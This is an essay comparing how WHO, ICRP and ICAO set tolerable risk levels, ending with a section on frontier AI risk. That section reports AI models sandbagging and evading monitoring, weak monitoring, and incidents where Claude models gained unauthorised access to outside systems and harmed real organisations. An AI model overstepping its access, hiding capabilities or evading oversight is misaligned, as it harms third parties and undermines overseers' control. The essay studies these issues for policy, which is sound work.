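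*Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Kumpel, Delaire and colleagues, 2018) examined 99 water supplies in 12 countries. Many of the supplies had considerable room for improvement. Managers at 82 of them credited their water safety plan with better infrastructure. The share of suppliers holding internal meetings on water safety rose from 16% to 60%, and the median number of microbial tests rose from 3 to 12 a year. The share of tests that met national standards did not change significantly, partly because many suppliers with data already reported full compliance. The weakest suppliers often had no earlier results to compare. The study had no control group, and its data on illness were too poor to analyse.

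These studies show that plans change how suppliers work, but the effect on health remains uncertain. This is partly because large outbreaks, like aircraft collisions, are too rare for analysts to measure the risk by counting them. A plan that prevented one large outbreak in 50 years would be well worth having, but a study of a few towns over a few years would probably not detect the benefit. The workload is modest for a large utility. In an earlier survey of the company that ran the French and Spanish supplies, managers estimated that introducing a plan took about 10.5 months of one person's work and maintaining it took four months a year.

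### Where plans are compulsory

By the late 2010s, suppliers in at least 93 countries had used water safety plans, but a country could be counted even if it had very few plans. WHO's *State of systems for drinking water, sanitation and hygiene* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown, based on answers from governments.

| Water safety plans or an equivalent | Urban supplies (103 countries) | Rural supplies (102 countries) |
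|---|---|---|
| Included in policy or regulation | 79% | 75% |
| Also required | 48% | 45% |
| Also carried out on a significant scale | 28% | 16% |

About 49 countries therefore require plans for urban supplies, and about 29 of them report carrying them out widely.

The European Union added the approach to its drinking water law in 2015 and made it compulsory in Directive (EU) 2020/2184, a requirement Gunnarsdottir (2020) noted shortly before the directive was adopted. Member states must ensure that risks in the areas that supply the water are assessed and managed by July 2027, and risks in treatment, storage and distribution by January 2029. They must also assess the risks from plumbing inside buildings by January 2029. Reviews follow at least every six years, and routine testing continues.

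The directive lets governments exempt some small suppliers from assessing their own systems. This spares them work they may be unable to do, but Iceland's experience suggests that small suppliers need the most help. Gunnarsdóttir, Garðarsson and Ólafsdóttir (2016) found that the microbiological quality of Iceland's water in 2010–2012 was mostly good at larger supplies but less so at smaller ones.

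### Plans that stay on paper

The main criticism of compulsory water safety plans is that a supplier can document its system and rank its hazards without changing how it treats the water. Reviews of existing plans give this some support. *Status of Water Safety Plan Development and Implementation in Uganda* (Kanyesigye, Marks and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 plans developed over 15 years and found them largely incomplete. In the Iranian city of Bukan, reviewers judged that the supplier had carried out 43.7% of what a full plan requires (*Development and implementation of water safety plans for groundwater resources*). The score was 75.2% for validation but only 1.1% for supporting programmes, which include staff training.

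Even a good audit score may not mean safer water. Kumpel and colleagues generally found no significant relationship between a supplier's score and the improvements they measured. Their data were too patchy to prove that audits are useless, but the result is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of safety. Many suppliers also said they could not afford to fix the hazards they had found, a problem that better documentation would not solve.

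However, compliance statistics can understate what a plan achieves. *Assessing the costs and benefits of Water Safety Plans*, a survey of 197 production units serving 10.6 million people, found better control of hazards that operators had overlooked. Compliance rates rarely improved, because most of the progress was on contaminants the law did not regulate.

Auditors could learn more from a plant's operating records than from its water safety plan, because the records show how often readings crossed their limits, how long each fault lasted and what the staff did about it. But someone has to visit the plant to read them. Only 21% of countries told WHO that they check urban drinking water at or close to the required frequency, and only 24% have at least three-quarters of the staff they need to regulate it.

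## Who chooses the numbers and by what right

National regulators answer to governments, and in a democracy governments answer to voters. The bodies that recommend the numbers answer less directly to the people exposed. ICRP's commissioners elect their own successors, WHO's staff and outside experts write the drinking water guidelines, and ICAO needs governments' votes to adopt its standards.

| | ICRP | WHO (drinking water) | ICAO |
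|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A commission of 13 people | WHO staff, advised by outside experts | A Council of 36 states, on the advice of expert panels |
| Who pays | Governments, industry and other donors, plus buyers of its publications | Member states' dues and voluntary contributions | Mainly member states' dues |
| Who has a say beforehand | Partner organisations and the public | Member states, and the public on some drafts | Member states |
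| Who can refuse | Any country | Any country | A majority of states together, or one state by notifying a difference |

### Who sits and who pays

ICRP's governing body, the Main Commission, approves all its official publications, including those that contain the dose limits. ICRP (2025) calls it a "self-perpetuating board" because its members elect the next commission every four years. Under the *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016), they are also the only voting members of ICRP, which is a charity, so no wider membership can vote them out. When they choose a successor, they must consider skills, knowledge and experience. The clause on appointments does not mention nationality or experience of being exposed to radiation.

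The ICRP has 13 commissioners for 2025–2029, of whom eight are from Europe, four from China, Japan or South Korea, and one from the United States. Its annual report lists 72 members of the four standing committees below them (ICRP, 2026). Exactly half of these members are from Britain, France, Japan or the United States. India, Brazil and Argentina have one member each, and no African country has any.

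ICRP is a small organisation with unpaid experts and an income of 1.0 to 1.3 million Canadian dollars a year. Between 2016 and 2020, 79% of its regular income came from voluntary contributions and the rest from royalties. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, agreed to give $229,900 between June 2025 and March 2028, according to its *C-2026 ICRP Contribution Agreement*. Spread evenly, that is about $82,000 a year, or 6 to 8% of ICRP's recent income. ICRP accepts contributions only on the understanding that donors cannot influence its work programme or its choice of members, but losing a donor of that size would still hurt its finances.

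WHO's water and sanitation unit led the work on the current edition of the guidelines, and all six regional offices took part in consultation with member states. Outside experts must declare their interests before they advise WHO. The guidelines' annex of contributors names hundreds of people who have attended meetings, written or reviewed text, or given advice since 2007. Most work in rich countries, but some are officials from Bhutan, Uganda and the Maldives. A few work for companies or trade bodies, including Coca-Cola, the mining company Rio Tinto and the International Manganese Institute. The annex does not give each person's role, so readers cannot tell the main author of a chapter from somebody who commented on one draft.

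States nominate most of the experts on ICAO's panels. The 2025 amendment on safety management, for example, came from panels on safety management, remotely piloted aircraft and aerodromes, according to ICAO. A standard then needs a two-thirds majority in the Council. Under the Chicago Convention, the Assembly elects the Council every three years and must give adequate representation to the states most important in air transport, those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and every major region of the world.

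Only ICAO's numbers pass through a body of states before publication, and even then only a few states may choose a given number. A technical panel agreed aviation's collision target, and the North Atlantic states added an overall target for their own region. Governments also consider ICRP's dose limits, but only after ICRP has chosen them, and mainly to decide whether to accept them.

### The case against leaving it to experts

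A specialist can estimate that a career at 20 mSv a year carries a 3.6% chance of a fatal cancer, but is no better qualified than the worker who receives the dose to judge whether the job is worth that risk. ICRP acknowledged this in 1990 when it called the choice of limit mainly a value judgment. WHO also writes that "society as a whole has a role to play" in judging what risk is acceptable. But it leaves that judgment to each country, and some countries simply copy the guideline value.

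The European Committee on Radiation Risk (2026), a private group that promotes a rival model of radiation risk, puts the objection to ICRP more harshly, calling the commission "self-selected", neither independent nor democratic, and funded by governments, the nuclear industry and the military. ICRP's own documents confirm that it chooses its own members and relies partly on money from governments and industry, but they do not show that donors have changed a recommendation. Faults in how ICRP chooses its members also do not make the rival risk model any more accurate.

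ICRP has contact with the regulated industry. In September 2025, for example, it held a two-day workshop in Ontario with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, on the "practicality and alignment" of the protection system. ICRP has good reason to ask plant operators whether its advice is workable, but a trade association can more easily afford to attend such meetings than a group of residents or contract welders can.

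ICRP's rules on conflicts of interest are also fairly narrow. Commissioners must declare any interest in the charity's transactions and leave a discussion if a personal interest might conflict with their duty to the charity. ICNIRP, a sister body for radio waves and other non-ionizing radiation, goes further. It bars industry employees from its commission and working groups, relies on grants from public bodies, and publishes every member's declaration of interests. ICRP could adopt the same rules on employment and declarations at little cost, but giving up industry money would be harder for an organisation with so small a budget.

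### The manganese dispute

Poor representation matters most if it leads to worse numbers, as it may have done with manganese. The metal is common in groundwater and can damage the nervous system at high doses. In 2011 WHO withdrew its guideline value of 400 micrograms per litre on the grounds that drinking water normally contains much less. Yet more than 50 countries had actual or potential drinking water above that concentration, and in Bangladesh alone more than 60 million people were probably drinking such water.

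Elsewhere in the same edition, WHO gave a different reason. Manganese stains laundry and spoils the taste of water at concentrations too low to harm health, so people would presumably refuse to drink water that contained enough to hurt them. But surveys in Bangladesh had already found people who had been drinking water with that much manganese for years, and families with only one well can't be as particular about taste as those with other sources.

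Critics who went through the 2011 edition in 2015 pointed out that WHO's review of manganese cited no research on human toxicity published after 2001. It had therefore missed a series of studies that linked manganese to learning and behaviour problems in children. They also objected to WHO's treatment of eight other inorganic substances. For boron, WHO had rounded the tolerable daily intake from 0.17 to 0.2 mg per kilogram in the middle of the calculation, although its policy is to round only at the end:

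0.17 × 60 × 0.4 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.0 mg per litre

0.2 × 60 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 2.4 mg per litre

The slip raised the published value by a fifth. The change for nickel was more troubling. WHO set aside several published animal studies, which supported a value of 20 micrograms per litre, and relied instead on one unpublished, industry-funded study that supported 130. WHO settled on 70, the concentration that would protect people from eczema. When the critics asked to borrow the unpublished study, the industry group refused.

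At its 2013 meetings, WHO recorded strong concern from developing countries about the withdrawal of the manganese value. In December 2020 it opened a new draft to public comment (WHO, 2020), and in the 2022 edition it set a provisional value of 80 micrograms per litre, a fifth of the withdrawn value. WHO (2022) based the calculation on bottle-fed babies.

The critics were therefore right that manganese needed a guideline value, but WHO took 11 years to correct itself. A manganese trade body was among the contributors, but this is weak evidence of undue influence because the new value is much stricter than the old one. Nickel remains a better example of the danger. WHO updated its guidance on nickel in 2022 but did not include it among the substances whose values it had revised.

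### The case for experts

Most countries could not do this work alone. A small regulator has neither the staff nor the reason to repeat decades of research on atomic bomb survivors. A single international review also makes it harder for a country to choose whichever study suits its industry.

Independence from governments also has advantages. A state that wants more reactors has an interest in looser dose limits, and ICRP's commissioners do not represent any state. By contrast, the North Atlantic states that have missed their aviation collision target since 2022 belong to the regional group that planned to consider whether the target is realistic. They know their airspace best, but they are also judging their own performance.

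Defenders can point to how widely governments have followed this advice voluntarily. Nearly all countries put ICRP's 1990 limits into law, and 134 have adopted WHO's value for arsenic. Mitchell and Frisbie (2023) explain in *A comprehensive survey and analysis of international drinking water regulations for inorganic chemicals* that WHO once published "International Standards" but has called them guidelines since 1984, to emphasise that countries should develop their own standards. Countries do use this freedom. The United States still has a limit of 50 mSv a year for workers, 35 years after ICRP advised against it, and 40 countries allow more arsenic than WHO recommends.

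A government may adopt a number because it lacks the means to examine it, which makes the record weaker evidence of agreement. Australia has the means to examine such numbers. When manganese in the water of remote communities exceeded the national guideline, health authorities in the Northern Territory asked for a review. NHMRC's *Manganese Evidence Evaluation Report* (2024) was part of the response and drew attention to new evidence from WHO and Health Canada. A ministry with two or three toxicologists has the same right to depart from WHO's advice but would find it much harder to defend a different figure.

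A state's freedom to refuse internationally agreed risk levels does not protect its citizens from the state's own choices. In Fukushima, ministries picked 20 mSv from ICRP's range, and parents heard about it afterwards.

### A test of legitimacy

In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging international institutions that make rules without a world government behind them. They did not demand global elections, which they considered unfeasible. In outline, an institution is legitimate under their standard if:

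- democratic states continue to consent to it;
- it does not take part in serious injustice, such as violations of basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative;
- its conduct roughly matches its own stated procedures and aims;
- outsiders can obtain the information and reasons they need to challenge it, and it revises its rules and goals in response.

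Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that claim a right to rule. ICRP and WHO only advise in these matters, so the test may not apply to them, but it seems fair to ask how well they would meet it because most governments turn the two bodies' numbers into law.

ICAO has the best claim to consent, because states vote on its standards and can notify it where their own rules differ. Governments consent to ICRP's limits indirectly, by continuing to adopt them. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly (2026), where WHO's member states vote, also asked WHO to continue working with ICRP and other bodies "to harmonize standards". WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) describes this as the Assembly's first resolution on radiation and health, and ICRP's *Chair Werner Rühm Attends World Health Assembly to Support Resolution* (2026) reports that ICRP's chair travelled to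 Geneva to support it. The states endorsed cooperation with ICRP but did not vote on any dose limit.

The three bodies rank in nearly the reverse order on giving reasons. ICRP published the calculations behind its dose limits, so a critic can redo them and dispute the judgment. ICAO's account of the collision target doesn't explain why the panel chose it. WHO called its cancer risk level arbitrary, which is honest but leaves critics with no argument to examine. WHO also fell short of its own procedures on boron.

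All three bodies plausibly provide a benefit that countries working separately could not match. ICRP and WHO therefore have a reasonably good claim to act as advisers. Their claim is much weaker if a government treats their advice as settling what risk its people should tolerate, because neither body has asked those people or has a mandate to decide for them.

### ICRP's review of its recommendations

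ICRP is now revising its 2007 general recommendations, and has consulted far more widely than it did over the lens of the eye. It began in 2021 with a paper inviting suggestions for changes. An online workshop that autumn drew about 1,500 participants from 100 countries, according to ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation*, and further papers in 2022 and 2023 summarised the responses. The Italian radiation protection association AIRP welcomed the early consultation and listed stakeholder involvement among its three most important issues.

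By the end of 2025, ICRP had 31 task groups, many of them working on topics for the revision. It forms new groups through an open call for experts and posts every draft report for public comment. In June 2025 it met its partner organisations in Vienna, and in October nearly 700 delegates from more than 50 countries attended its symposium in Abu Dhabi in person or online. One task group is reconsidering what makes a dose tolerable and a precaution reasonable. Four of the 13 commissioners helped write *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection*, a 2026 paper on the same subject.

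A planning group will now coordinate the drafting of the new recommendations, which ICRP expects to issue around 2030. The group may hold further meetings with interested parties and must consider their comments and the likely practical effects of any changes. Its members are six commissioners and the head of ICRP's secretariat. Six of the seven are based in Europe and one in Canada.

The review addresses the complaint that ICRP does not listen more fully than it addresses the complaint that ICRP chooses its own members. Anyone with an internet connection and enough technical knowledge can now comment, but the commissioners decide which comments to accept, and none of the steps ICRP has announced would change how they are elected. ICRP could go further without giving governments control, for example by reserving seats for experts from regions that have none, or by asking panels of workers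 and residents, before it drafts the limits, what risks they would tolerate.

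## What carries over to catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers fear catastrophes such as a biological weapon made with a model's help and AI systems that escape human control. ICRP recommends a tolerable level of risk for radiation, but no international body does so for these risks. Several research groups want AI companies to learn how to set one from aviation and nuclear power.

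### What researchers propose

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Under the paper's scheme, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets a measurable threshold for danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and another for safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests that its filters block. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the safeguard threshold or pause.

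ICAO similarly turned its collision target into limits on altimeter errors, but it had a formula connecting the two. AI companies have mostly skipped the first step, defining a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on this step. The companies often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. These scores are for the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

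The scheme lets each company choose its own risk tolerance. ICAO similarly let each state choose an acceptable level of safety performance, with poor results. Vague wording also weakens the law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a developer that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause would be hard to fine for not pausing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what remains unresolved at each stage of risk management, including how to set criteria and decide whether a risk is acceptable. By design, it proposes no solutions, and therefore no risk tolerance. It separates problems on which scientists disagree from those where the right practice is known but companies have not adopted it. A regulator can fix the second kind by enforcing good practice, but enforcement will not produce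 a risk estimate that scientists do not know how to make.

The figures that people most often borrow for AI come from aircraft certification and British policy, not international agreements, so they are weak evidence of what the world has agreed to tolerate. Regulators certifying an airliner expect each system failure that would destroy it, taken separately, to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹). This criterion is easily confused with ICAO's collision target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The other popular figures are yearly risks of death of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ for people near British nuclear plants, the same boundaries that HSE uses for the public in general.

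### What a clean record proves

Frontier AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, which says little about how likely one is. If the chance each year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only values of *p* that would make such luck less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

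A clean century would therefore show only that the yearly risk is below about 3%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, HSE's limit for members of the public, would take 30,000 years. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. (For so few years the approximation is poor, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

Even that assumes the risk was the same every year. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023, when models were much weaker, is hardly evidence about the risk in 2027. And if the catastrophe would kill everyone, people can only observe a record without one.

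Aviation has the same statistical problem, so the lack of catastrophes does not by itself rule out a numerical target for AI. It is a bigger obstacle to learning, because aviation and nuclear safety improved through accidents that the rest of the world survived. Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible or global disaster would leave no chance to improve in this way.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

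A rate per flight hour works because an hour of flying means roughly the same thing for every airliner. An hour of AI does not. Suppose that a regulator allowed 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour of operation. For a single copy of a model running all year, that would be:

8,760 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0000088, or one in 114,000 years

But a company can run many copies of a model at once. With a million copies, the same rate would allow nearly nine catastrophes a year. Counting conversations or training runs instead would create a similar problem, since one run may produce a harmless model and the next a dangerous one.

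This problem is easier to solve than the lack of data. For a worldwide catastrophe, the natural measure is the probability per calendar year from all AI systems together, because that is the risk people face. The older fields also had to settle such questions by convention. ICAO, for example, chose to count accidents rather than deaths. But a company could not work out from a yearly total what it may do, so somebody would still have to divide the total up.

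### Harm to everyone at once

Limits on individual risk borrowed from other fields give absurd results when a single event could kill everybody, because each person's risk of death equals the probability of the event. HSE's upper limit for members of the public, one in 10,000 a year, would permit about a 1% chance of human extinction per century.

HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, 50 deaths no more than once in 5,000 years, gives a very different answer. It allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If a regulator kept that average for an event that killed all eight billion people, the limit would be:

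0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about one in 800 billion a year

HSE never intended either figure for this purpose. The first seems far too lenient, and nobody could show that the second had been met. They differ by a factor of 80 million, so choosing between individual and societal risk would matter far more than fine-tuning the number.

The case for an international figure is also stronger when the harm would be worldwide. WHO can leave each country to decide how much arsenic to tolerate because the people who drink the water live there. If one country tolerates a high risk of losing control of AI, people in every other country bear that risk too.

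### Attackers, tests and rapid change

Collision models treat errors as random, but someone who wants a weapon will look for the weakest safeguard and share whatever works. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the next attack. Aviation also faces deliberate attacks, and it handles security separately from the collision target. An AI tolerance could likewise cover only accidents, but it would then leave out one of the main dangers people want it to control.

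Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Stelling and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do. People distort measurements in the older fields too, as when a doctor leaves a dosimeter in a drawer, but caesium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. This difference seems the hardest to get around, because more tests of the same kind will not reveal the error.

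Rapid change is a smaller obstacle to setting a tolerance. If people will accept a risk of one in a million a year, they have no reason to change their minds when a company releases a new model. But the risk estimate goes out of date. Analysts can base this year's estimate of collision risk over the North Atlantic on last year's flights because the aircraft are mostly the same, but evidence about an AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

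### Were the older numbers any better founded?

Defenders of a numerical tolerance can reply that the older numbers also rest on models and extrapolation. Nobody has observed a collision rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or the extra cancers that 1 mSv a year may cause. Regulators could not have set these numbers if they had waited for direct evidence.

The reply rebuts the claim that a number is worthless unless somebody can count the events, but it does less to show that anyone can estimate AI risk now. In each older field, analysts extrapolated from something they had measured. Researchers counted cancers among atomic bomb survivors, then extrapolated linearly to low doses. Aviation analysts measured height errors, then calculated how often two aircraft would overlap. For AI, researchers can measure what models do in tests, but they have no observed catastrophes to extrapolate from and no tested formula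 for calculating the probability of a catastrophe from test results.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Training may simply have taught models to do well on the available tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over the next few months.

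The value judgment about how much risk to tolerate does carry over. ICRP decided what lifetime risk was too high for a worker while the cancer estimates were still uncertain by a factor of two or more. Governments could similarly debate what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate, although nobody can measure that probability yet. They would then know what they were asking companies to demonstrate, even if no company could yet do so.

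### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses its own catastrophic risk in reports that outside evaluators have reviewed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models as of July, uses words rather than probabilities to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, it describes undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", and any resulting catastrophic harm as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

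Readers can attach very different numbers to these words. Suppose that one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, while another takes them to mean 5% and 55%. If every such model attempted catastrophic harm, the chance that it would go unmitigated would be:

First reader: 0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.3%

Second reader: 0.05 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.3%

Both readers could agree with every sentence and still have in mind probabilities that differ more than sevenfold. A percentage would expose that disagreement, although a made-up one would be no better as evidence than a word.

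Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

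The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. It concerns the chance of catastrophic harm, but its main reason for reassurance is that models lack capability, and that reassurance will weaken as they improve.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, agreeing that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as negative. By November, METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

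### A limit based on perplexity

If limited capability is the main reason that risk is low, limiting capability directly is worth considering. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, with perplexity as a shared measure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later.

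Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives, on a geometric average, a probability of one in eight to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as models improve.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a value for that limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company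 that broke the rules.

The proposal to use perplexity concerns a model's capability. ICRP can convert a radiation dose into an approximate cancer risk, but nobody has an equivalent coefficient for converting perplexity into risk. Two models could have the same perplexity and pose very different risks if one had stronger safeguards or access to more dangerous tools.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It captures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success.

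Models with similar loss can differ widely in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was less capable.

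Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by changing the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit that covered only pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

These are good objections to using loss alone, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to the danger itself, but even a perfect score for it would not measure how likely a model is to evade monitoring.

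### What AI could borrow now

The management practices of the older fields transfer more easily than their numeric risk levels. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied the best current practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that AI companies can adopt governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop the methods for analysing risk.

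One thing worth copying is the habit of dividing up a total. Suppose that governments agreed to tolerate a worldwide risk of one in 100,000 a year, and that ten companies each faced three kinds of catastrophic danger. Equal shares would be:

0.00001 ÷ (10 × 3) ≈ 0.00000033, or one in three million a year

If every company instead allowed itself a risk of one in 100,000 for each danger, the total would be about one in 3,300. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A fixed total would help prevent this. Nobody can yet verify that a company is keeping to a share of one in three million, and aviation's equal splits fitted the evidence badly. But even a rough budget would make each company justify its risk as part of the industry's total.

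Reporting near misses is more immediately useful. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did. It found the fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

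The incident rate depends almost entirely on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so dividing by all of them shows little about how it behaves when it has one.

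Aviation analysts can work out how much a large height deviation adds to the risk of a collision. AI has no equivalent formula, so AI incidents are more useful for finding faults than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Independent measurement also matters, and aviation agencies do not rely on an aircraft's altimeter to check its own accuracy. In Anthropic's wider search, however, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage.

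Auditors can check whether safeguards are working without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters' coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. An auditor with access to the logs could have found the gap much sooner, just as an inspector checking a water safety plan can see whether a waterworks kept its ultraviolet lamp on.

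Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify. This concern applies to a claim that misalignment is unlikely, but auditors could verify a claim that a filter was running. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and is an early counterpart to aviation's regional monitoring.

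The public may be unable to check evaluators' conclusions even when the evaluators themselves have good access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust, whereas ICRP's critics can redo its dose calculations.

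Optimization below the limit also suits AI, because the risk estimates are uncertain, but the frameworks' thresholds work more like the NRC's proposed "graded approach". A company just below a threshold should still have to adopt cheap, effective safeguards. As with radiation, the hard part would be deciding when a safeguard costs too much for the risk it removes.

Any early AI limit should be provisional. WHO's arsenic value shows that a provisional number can help, but also that people come to mistake it for a safe level. An AI limit would therefore need a published explanation of what it leaves uncontrolled and what evidence would change it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, so each revision should also come with a record of what changed and why.

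ICRP expects its current revision to take nearly a decade. For AI, a review every six months would be more appropriate, with an extra review whenever a new model crosses a warning threshold or an incident reveals a danger missed in the last assessment.
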